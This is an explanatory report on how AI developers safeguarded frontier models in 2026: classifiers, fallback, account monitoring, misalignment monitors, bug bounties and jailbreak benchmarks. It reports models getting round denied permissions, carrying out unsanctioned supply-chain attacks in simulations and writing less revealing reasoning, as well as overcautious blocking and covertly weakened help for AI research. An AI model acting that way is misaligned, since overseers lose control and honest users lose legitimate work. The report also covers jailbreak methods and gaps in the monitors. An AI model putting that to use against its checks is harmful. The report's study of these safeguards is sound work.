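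The margin also helps limit the harm from jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier blocks only dangerous requests, any behaviour a jailbreak unlocks is dangerous, but if it also blocks a wide margin of harmless requests, the unlocked behaviour may well be harmless. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then had been minor in this sense. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

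The payroll request shows how a boundary can move. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it counted searches for security flaws as ambiguous, so the classifiers blocked them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that Fable 5.1 could look for flaws but not develop exploits for them. Otherwise, Anthropic designed the new version's safeguards to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as before.

The permission covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not compiled programs. This is a sensible rough test of who is asking, since a company has the source code of its own payroll software and a thief usually has only the compiled program. The test works less well for open-source software, because anyone can read its source code.

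### What Fable's classifiers cover

The cybersecurity classifiers cover writing attack code and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic included these other parts because it found that Mythos-class models could carry them out too. Fable 5.1 still hands over requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

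Since the August update, Fable 5 has answered far more questions about health and school biology, but it still hands over a large share of dual-use work in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design.

Another classifier looks for *distillation*, the use of one model's answers to train another. Distillers often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic treats this as a safety problem because a copy could have nearly the same abilities without the safeguards, although preventing copies also protects its business. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's side of a conversation while keeping the record of its earlier reasoning. (An API is a connection through which other software uses a model.)

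Anthropic handled the classifier for work on frontier AI models badly at first. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 originally gave weaker help with such work without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the system so that it either refuses openly or tells the user that another model is answering. A hidden limit may be harder for an attacker to study, but honest users cannot tell a restricted answer from the model's best work.

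### Fallback to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the system normally reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. Opus 4.8 handles hacking requests, and the newer Opus 5 handles requests about biology, chemistry and building frontier AI. Neither answers attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

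The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back to Fable. It may switch to Opus again after that, because the original request is still in it. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

Opus has its own safeguards and may also block a request that falls back to it. But the payroll program's owner may still get useful help from Opus with a test exploit, while a thief gets no more than a less capable model can provide. Both the classifier and the choice of the second model therefore limit the danger. OpenAI's fallback for GPT-5.6 was similar but not automatic. After a block in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, users could choose to send the request to a less capable model.

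Anthropic also uses pricing as a minor safeguard, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the other safeguards. It charges for requests that the biology, distillation and frontier-AI classifiers block before Fable has written anything. It does not charge for early blocks in other areas, where false positives are more common.

### Accounts and patterns

OpenAI worries less about one harmful answer than about a long series of them, because it thinks a serious attacker would need repeated help. Suppose a harmful project requires ten answers, and each request has a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance of getting all ten answers on the first try is about 6 in a million. But someone who can keep trying would need only about 33 requests on average, and the safeguards would block about 23 of them. The classifiers alone would not stop this person, but 23 blocks would give OpenAI good reason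 to look at the account.

A universal jailbreak would undermine this defence because it could produce all ten answers with few or no blocks. OpenAI therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks and is less concerned about tricks that work for a single task.

When an account passes a set level of risk, OpenAI's automated systems examine it more closely, and in some cases a person does too. The company may add monitoring, restrict the account's access to hacking or biology abilities, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI also trained Astra to have a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. With it on, Astra refuses most dual-use hacking requests it would normally accept, so it might answer the payroll request on one account and refuse it on another.

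OpenAI calls action against whole accounts "a coarse tool". One business account may serve thousands of people, so OpenAI lets API customers attach an identifier to each end user. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off the rest.

Anthropic also searches past activity for patterns of misuse, which requires keeping records. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it introduced a rule that it keeps all business traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. It says it logs each time staff look at the data, deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and does not use it for training. The records help it find false positives and attacks spread over many requests.

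Some businesses cannot let Anthropic retain their data, so Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated monitoring still checks these records, but by default the customer's staff do any human review. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, eligible customers can use the model without any data retention until the new system is ready. The classifiers still work for these customers, but for now Anthropic has no stored conversations to search for patterns that emerge over time.

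### Monitoring what an agent does

Now suppose the payroll program's rightful owner asks an AI agent to repair the flaws. Nobody has bad intentions, but the agent might delete old payment records without permission. A misuse classifier could easily miss this because the request itself is legitimate.

OpenAI runs a misalignment monitor on Astra. It examines the agent's actions, the conversation and the *chain of thought* (the reasoning the model writes out as it works). The monitor looks for signs that the agent is going beyond its instructions, such as moving private data without permission or making destructive changes that nobody asked for. If it detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the task. OpenAI says users of ChatGPT or Codex may then be able to review the action and let the agent continue, whereas a task run through the API stops.

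The monitor works alongside the agent, so the agent does not have to wait for approval before each step. This saves time, but the agent can do harm, such as permanently deleting records, before the monitor stops the task. The monitor is therefore better at limiting a long series of harmful actions than at preventing the first.

Some API connections also get less protection. OpenAI does not monitor Astra in this way on its older Chat Completions API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On some requests through the newer Responses API, the monitor can send an alert but cannot link separate requests into one task or automatically pause that task.

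OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company applies this kind of monitoring to all external work in which Astra uses tools, "with significant compute cost". The monitoring relies on the model revealing what it is doing in its chain of thought, but OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information there.

### Fable and Astra compared

| Layer | Claude Fable | GPT-6 Astra |
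|---|---|---|
| Areas with their own classifiers | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; frontier AI development; distillation | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry |
| After a classifier flags an exchange | An Opus model usually answers, and the user sees a notice | A second model reviews the exchange and blocks high-risk answers |
| Account history | Searches of stored traffic for patterns of misuse | Stricter refusals and wider monitoring for risky accounts; suspensions and bans |
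| Unauthorised actions by the model | Alignment training; approval steps and classifiers for agents | Alignment training; a monitor that can pause or stop a task |

Anthropic's most distinctive safeguard limits what a blocked user loses, while OpenAI's restricts what the model can do without permission.

### Bug bounties and rapid response

Neither company expects its safeguards to stop every attack, so both try to find jailbreaks before criminals do. In its 2025 classifier research, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for jailbreaks and offered up to $15,000. It also ran a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses, before it launched Fable 5. When it restored access to the model in the summer of 2026, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems, where researchers could submit possible jailbreaks for hacking.

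Reports vary greatly in importance, so Anthropic drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

A trick that gets a model to point out one well-known bug in the payroll program would score low on the first two criteria. A method that was already available online and produced new attacks on many systems on the first try would score high on all four. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

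OpenAI also has a 24-hour response programme. When it receives a report, it reproduces the jailbreak, adds a protection and tests again. It repeats old attacks on new models too, because improving a model in one respect can reopen a gap the company had closed.

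## Have safeguards kept pace with capability?

Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its framework "is designed to address risks in proportion to their severity". OpenAI has also called for safeguards that keep pace with capability. The best-protected models now have much stronger safeguards than in early 2025, but companies added them in jumps, usually one subject at a time, and some developers of very capable models added few.

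### Major releases since 2025

The risk ratings in this table are the developers' own, and "public" includes paying customers.

| Date | Model | Risk rating | Main safeguards | First users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No safety report at launch | No public account at launch | Public |
| Apr 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 | Brief safety document | None that Meta can enforce on downloaded copies | Public, open-weight |
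| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | AI Safety Level 3 | Classifiers for biological weapons | Public |
| Summer 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | Biology of highest concern; low misuse risk overall | Measures against political bias and flattery, among others | Public |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No threshold for hacking | Nothing that blocks hacking requests | Public |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert threshold for hacking, below the critical level | Existing protections stayed on | Public |
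| Early 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 | No published framework | Trained refusals | Public, open-weight |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Too risky for general release | Limited access | Vetted organisations |
| Apr 2026 | xAI's Grok 4.20 | Safeguards "appropriate for its capability threshold" | Refusal training, among others | Public |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No published framework | Trained refusals | Public, open-weight |
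| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Substantial risk of uplift in hacking and biology | Classifiers in four areas, fallback, 30-day records | Fable: public, with a suspension in June. Mythos: vetted organisations |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Activation classifiers, wider blocking of hacking | Public |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical for hacking | Stronger refusals, stricter settings for risky accounts, misalignment monitor | Public; testers only for advanced hacking work |
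| Autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | Argon assessed against weapons and hacking thresholds | For Argon, checks during use and action against accounts | Selected cyberdefenders |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Better at hacking than version 5.1 | More precise classifiers | Fable: public. Mythos: vetted organisations |

In early 2025, companies sometimes released a leading model without explaining its risks. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro with no safety report, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google later published a short one, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported that experts criticised both it and Meta's similar document for Llama 4. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

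Google's reporting has since improved. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers a framework with four areas of severe risk and an exploratory approach to misalignment. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has sections on safeguards during use, enforcement against accounts, and control of the model.

In May 2025, Anthropic came close to matching safeguards to capability. It released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard and the less capable Sonnet 4 under the looser Level 2. But the extra classifiers covered biological weapons, and Opus 4.6, released the following year, still had no blocking safeguards for cybersecurity. OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and says it has strengthened its hacking safeguards at every launch since.

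Anthropic later had to extend its hacking restrictions to its second-tier models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams must now apply to use the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of long, multi-stage attacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to vetted organisations. Restricting only the most expensive model soon becomes inadequate because cheaper models gain the same abilities.

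Google responded to the hacking risk mainly by limiting access. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Argon's first release, to selected defenders through the Fairwind programme. Google did the same with Carbon, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented as Google's strongest model. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Carbon already topped a general AI ranking while only cyberdefenders could use it.

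xAI reacted less to its own findings. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported biology skills well above those of human experts, but rated the overall risk of misuse as low because controls on weapons already existed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gave refusal training as its example of an appropriate safeguard.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra

OpenAI has published enough about these two models to set the growth in safeguards beside the growth in ability.

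| Measure | Who ran the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking jailbreaks that got past the model | OpenAI | 41% | 8.5% | 4.8 times fewer |
| Harmful biology requests not refused | SecureBio | 33.8% | 17.1% | 2 times fewer |
| Hidden instructions that hijacked the model within 15 tries | Gray Swan | 27% | 8.5% | 3.2 times fewer |
| Hacking challenges solved on real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 2.5 times more |
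| Average success in long attack scenarios | Irregular | 27% | 59% | 2.2 times more |
| Attacks on software modelled on OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 10 times more |
| Prediction of viral shell assembly (correlation with lab results) | OpenAI | 0.529 | 0.528 | None |

The first row restates OpenAI's refusal rates of 59% for Sol and 91.5% for Astra, measured with the production classifiers off. The comparison probably favours Astra, because OpenAI built its fixed sets of jailbreaks with attacker models that targeted earlier GPT models. However, half of the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had not simply memorised the attacks.

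SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested both models with safeguards on. Of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, Astra let through half as many as Sol. Part of that gain came from greater strictness, since Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested attacks that hide instructions in material an agent might read while working, such as a command to steal data placed in a web page.

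OpenAI also ran automated attacks on the whole system, including the classifiers. One part of this testing used about 200,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. Searches for new kinds of jailbreak found some that produced help with attack code, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms then looked for jailbreaks that broke OpenAI's rules without making the model much less capable. They found none, even though OpenAI told them which safeguards had blocked their attempts, information ordinary users don't get.

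On hacking, the safeguards improved by roughly as much as the model did, though the comparison depends on the test used. Successful jailbreaks fell fivefold, which more than offsets the increases of 2.2 and 2.5 times measured by Irregular, a security lab, but not the tenfold increase on OpenAI's internal test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that progress varied with difficulty. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any of the hardest.

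In biology, safeguards improved out of proportion to the models' ability. Astra was no better than Sol at predicting viral shells, although it did better on some other biology tests. On a separate set of severe biology requests, OpenAI found that the share of unsafe answers from the model alone rose from 4.2% for GPT-5.5 to 5.7% for Sol, then fell to 0.2% for Astra. OpenAI evidently strengthened its models' refusals when it had a better training method, whether or not the danger in biology had just grown.

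### Testing Fable 5

The launch of Fable 5 is the best example of safeguards keeping pace. Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking restrictions, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing attack code. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because the classifiers routed those tasks to the older model. People who did not try to get past the safeguards therefore got almost none of the underlying model's added hacking ability.

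Several groups tried to get past the safeguards. In a bug bounty run for Anthropic, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Professional testers also failed to find one for the long tasks an agent carries out. An unnamed partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing attack code and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

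The UK's AI Security Institute had more success, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. The 1,000 hours therefore don't guarantee that anyone else would need as long. An hour's work by a government team that specialises in breaking AI systems can produce very different results from an hour's work by a part-time bounty hunter. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June was narrower. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

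In older results from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the later of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system.

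A similar result followed in spring 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including requests to agents. The experts needed six hours to find it, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem stopped them from checking OpenAI's fix.

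### The same attacks on four developers

Each company designs its own tests, so the results can't show which company protects its models best. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, partly filled this gap in July 2026 by running the same attacks on four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 more with guidance from experts. They tested these on requests about cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

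| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

All four were flagship models, so differences in capability can't easily explain a gap this wide. Gemini 3.1 Pro had even reached Google's alert threshold for hacking, an early warning below the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, points out that other developers already use defences against every weakness the researchers found.

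xAI's newer model was not better protected overall than the one before it. Experts had found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and found none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as its predecessor or more.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good results, but they show only that cheap, widely available attacks failed. Even with no successes in 1,000 random attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, which a serious attacker would use. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, though the AI Security Institute's experts had found one within hours that spring. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI's tests, or FAR.AI's attacks may have been too simple to find it.

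The security company F5 reported similar results in August in *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026). Fable 5 ranked first for both capability and security, while Grok 4.5 entered the ranking at the bottom.

Across a larger group of models, capability is a poor predictor of resistance to jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, gives an R² of 0.097 between capability scores and resistance, meaning that differences in capability account for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. Davies credits the improvements to engineering work on safeguards. He also found that resistance varied widely by subject, with about five hours needed to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content.

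### Open-weight models

The leading Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, as Meta did with Llama 4, so trained refusals are the main safeguard they can add.

An open-weight model can be harder to jailbreak than some models that run only on their developers' computers. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of model safety, gave two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 models scores above 99 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. Claude 4.5 scored 98.5, GPT-5 scored 90.2 and Gemini 3 scored 70.4. The Qwen models also did well against attacks that changed in response to their answers, so they had not just learned a list of known tricks.

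Results vary widely between open-weight models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but that its safeguards failed almost completely under attack. Davies found open-weight systems 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Even a high score like Qwen's applies only to the model as its developer released it. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so they don't need a jailbreak. The developer can improve refusals in the next version but can't fix copies that people already have. F5 found in August 2026 that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones in capability while the gaps in security stayed the same. If that continues, increasingly capable models will be available without enforceable safeguards.

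### Safeguards against misalignment

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's tests of unauthorised behaviour. When a task ran into a warning or a denied permission, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of tests at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 19% for Astra. In simulated office work where the models weren't told to ask for approval, the share of tasks with an unintended outcome fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra.

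In an outside test reported by the AI Security Institute on 28 September 2026, however, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs or organisations rely on.) This result and OpenAI's can both be right, because a model may respect an explicit warning and still overstep when there isn't one. OpenAI cautioned in its system card that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't mean Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

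Anthropic's models have had similar problems. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens a safeguard that Astra's greater ability makes more important.

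### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute grades leading AI companies on their safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside researchers and governance experts examined evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

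| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

For the eight companies in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the average score fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The top three companies' scores hardly changed, although a small drop lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ to C. Only Meta's score improved, helped by a more detailed safety framework.

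These grades are meant to reflect an absolute standard, so a flat score during rapid progress suggests that safety practice as a whole did not keep up. But the index also covers matters such as whistleblowing, military work and lobbying, so a company could build an excellent classifier without raising its overall grade much. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, too early to include Astra's safeguards or the test results for Fable 5.

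The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, argued that companies had abandoned promises to match safeguards to capability and now planned to release models even when this was demonstrably unsafe. He is right that several companies weakened their pledges to pause. His prediction about releases looks too harsh for Fable 5 and Astra, since both companies strengthened their safeguards considerably before releasing them.

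### More layers, more blocks or more money?

People may mean three things by "proportionally more safeguards", and more layers comes closest to what happened. Anthropic had weapons classifiers on Opus 4, and by Fable 5 it had classifiers in four areas, backed by a fallback and stored records. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 and a monitor for misaligned actions with Astra. Each addition followed a rise in ability, but sometimes the safeguards came late. Opus 4.6, for example, had no blocks on hacking.

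The number of blocked requests rose and then partly fell. Anthropic blocked far more requests with Fable 5 than before, then narrowed its biology filters two months later. With Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin for hacking because the model had become better at hacking. This is the clearest case of blocking in response to capability. Anthropic also reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but it did not count the harmless requests it blocks on purpose. Fable 5.2 was more capable again, and Anthropic blocked fewer requests with it.

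Money and staff are harder to judge. Anthropic doubled its safeguards team for one launch, and OpenAI reported how much computing it used for part of its testing of Astra, but single figures can't show whether spending rose as fast as capability.

"More layers" therefore describes Anthropic and OpenAI, as long as it means that safeguards increased in steps rather than smoothly. It describes Google less well, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was still easy to jailbreak in July 2026 and Google's stronger measures came with Gemini 4. None of the three meanings describes xAI or the open-weight developers, whose models became more capable without a similar increase in safeguards that hold up under attack.

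## What do the safeguards cost the people who use the models?

Most of the people a safeguard stops have done nothing wrong, even if the safeguard is accurate. Suppose ten of a million requests to a model are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one flagged request in a thousand is harmful. The others are *false positives*, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or reroutes.

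Catching every harmful request would hardly change this ratio, because nearly all the flags come from the 999,990 harmless requests. Lowering the error rate on harmless requests would help much more. At 0.1%, the classifier would flag about 1,000 of them, and one flag in a hundred would be right.

Wrongful blocks also become more likely over long sessions. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking the user, a programmer whose session involves 50 checks has about a 40% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, assuming the errors are independent. In practice errors cluster, because someone whose work is full of words like "virus" or "exploit" will trigger the same classifier repeatedly.

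### Who gets blocked

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions at launch. With an average this low, a small group of people can still be blocked much more often. Suppose 1,000 people each use the model once, and 40 of them are biologists or security workers. If all 40 hit a block and only 5 of the other 960 do, the average is 4.5%, but the 40 can't use the model for their jobs.

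Those numbers are invented, but complaints from security workers at launch fit the pattern. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* quotes her and the security veteran Matt Suiche, who said that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, told CSO magazine that Fable handed over his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. His account also appears on longform.social.

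These are a few experts' early impressions, and people post about a strange refusal more readily than about a normal answer, so we can't use them to estimate how often Fable was wrong. Lee's complaint still matters because defenders lost help with incident response, which is what a company does after a break-in, and forensics, which is how it finds out what the intruder took.

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

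A blocked user usually gets an answer from an Opus model, so the loss depends on how much better Fable's answer would have been. At launch, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, said Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 and other frontier models by 10 to 20 points. The user may not notice the difference on a simple question, but they lose the ability they chose Fable for when a classifier mistakes a long programming task for hacking.

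The user may also pay twice. If a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for what Fable has already read and written, then charges separately for the Opus answer. At Fable 5.2's standard prices, a request with 100,000 tokens of code that a classifier stops after 2,000 tokens of output costs $0.88 before Opus writes anything. Anthropic does credit part of the cost of having Opus read the conversation from the start.

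Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* calls the interruptions a major source of criticism from developers.

Other users may try to get round the blocks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) predicted that the first document most security teams shared about Fable would be a list of prompts that avoid the fallback. If that happens, false positives would harm safety as well as convenience, because honest professionals would learn to write jailbreaks and their attempts would make malicious ones harder to spot.

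### Biology from June to August

The safeguards hurt biologists most. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests, even though it knew that most of the people asking were harmless.

People with no interest in laboratory work also noticed the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the blocking became a running joke, with one user saying that Fable still refused to explain how babies are made. Other users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

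Working scientists lost more. In blind comparisons at Anthropic, scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The company's protein designers also used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. These are the company's own results, and a hypothesis that a scientist likes may still be wrong. But they suggest that the fallback hurt biologists more than most users, because biology was one of the subjects where the new model had improved most.

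The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, so patients could get help more often with lab results or symptoms, and doctors and nurses could use Fable for more clinical tasks. The change reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on 6 August, but customers who used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

The update did little for professional research, and Anthropic said Fable was still not usable for that or for drug development. Better classifiers can't fully solve this problem. They can let through plainly harmless requests, such as a school textbook question about cell division. But a scientist making a live vaccine and someone who wants to spread the disease both have to grow the pathogen. If they send the same request, a classifier can't tell them apart from the text, so the developer needs to know who is asking.

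Most of the gain from the 85% drop in fallbacks went to people with everyday questions, so biologists didn't necessarily regain 85% of what they had lost. Some scientists had also stopped asking. In a comment on Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, a researcher who builds language models for genomes wrote that they wouldn't even try to talk to Fable. Counts of blocked requests don't include people who have given up, because they no longer send requests that could be blocked.

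### Hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's limits on frontier AI work in one paragraph of the 319-page system card. It wrote that the model would use "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" and that users would not see them.

An engineer might ask Fable to help speed up the software that spreads a training run across thousands of chips, and get back code that works but runs slowly. The engineer could then spend a week looking for a fault in the chips, or conclude that the whole approach was bad, whereas an open refusal would have taken up only a minute.

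Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). As with the 5% average, the burden is concentrated on a small group. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have weakened the answers to about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send much more traffic than average, so their share would be lower, but still far above 0.03%.

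The policy drew fierce criticism, much of it from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would increase its own power by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

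Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, warned that the limits would hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. His warning is probably too broad, because Anthropic's current rules describe a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and working on the infrastructure for large training runs. Most medical researchers don't need help with these tasks, though a group that trains its own large medical model might.

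Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch, apologising and saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". That week it began openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did with requests about hacking and biology, and giving API users a reason for each refusal. On 11 June, Anthropic noted in the system card's changelog that an earlier version had described the original safeguards.

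Willison also quoted the company's explanation, which describes a real difficulty. If users see a notice each time a classifier blocks them, an attacker can reword the request until no notice appears. The developer must then train the classifier to catch the rewordings too, which takes time and makes it catch more innocent requests. Without a notice, an attacker can't easily tell which wording worked, so the developer can aim the classifier at a smaller set of requests and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

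| | Visible limit | Hidden limit |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker | Can see which wordings a classifier blocks | Has to guess from the quality of the answer |
| The classifier | Must withstand probing, so it takes longer to build | Can cover fewer requests and be ready sooner |
| An honest user who sets it off by mistake | Can rephrase, complain or use another model | May trust a bad answer |

The explanation leaves out that hidden limits make wrongful blocks harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report wrongful blocks and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers, but users can't report a block they don't know about. A hidden classifier may therefore seem to have few false positives partly because they go unreported. Once users know that Fable's answers are sometimes limited without notice, anyone who gets a poor answer on a related subject also has reason to wonder whether it was deliberate,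 even if no limit was applied.

Lambert similarly had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, but the secrecy damaged his trust in the company more than an open restriction would have. After the reversal, he could at least test whether Fable was restricting him in his own work. He wanted Anthropic to go further and give academics and nonprofit researchers access without these safeguards. Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals.

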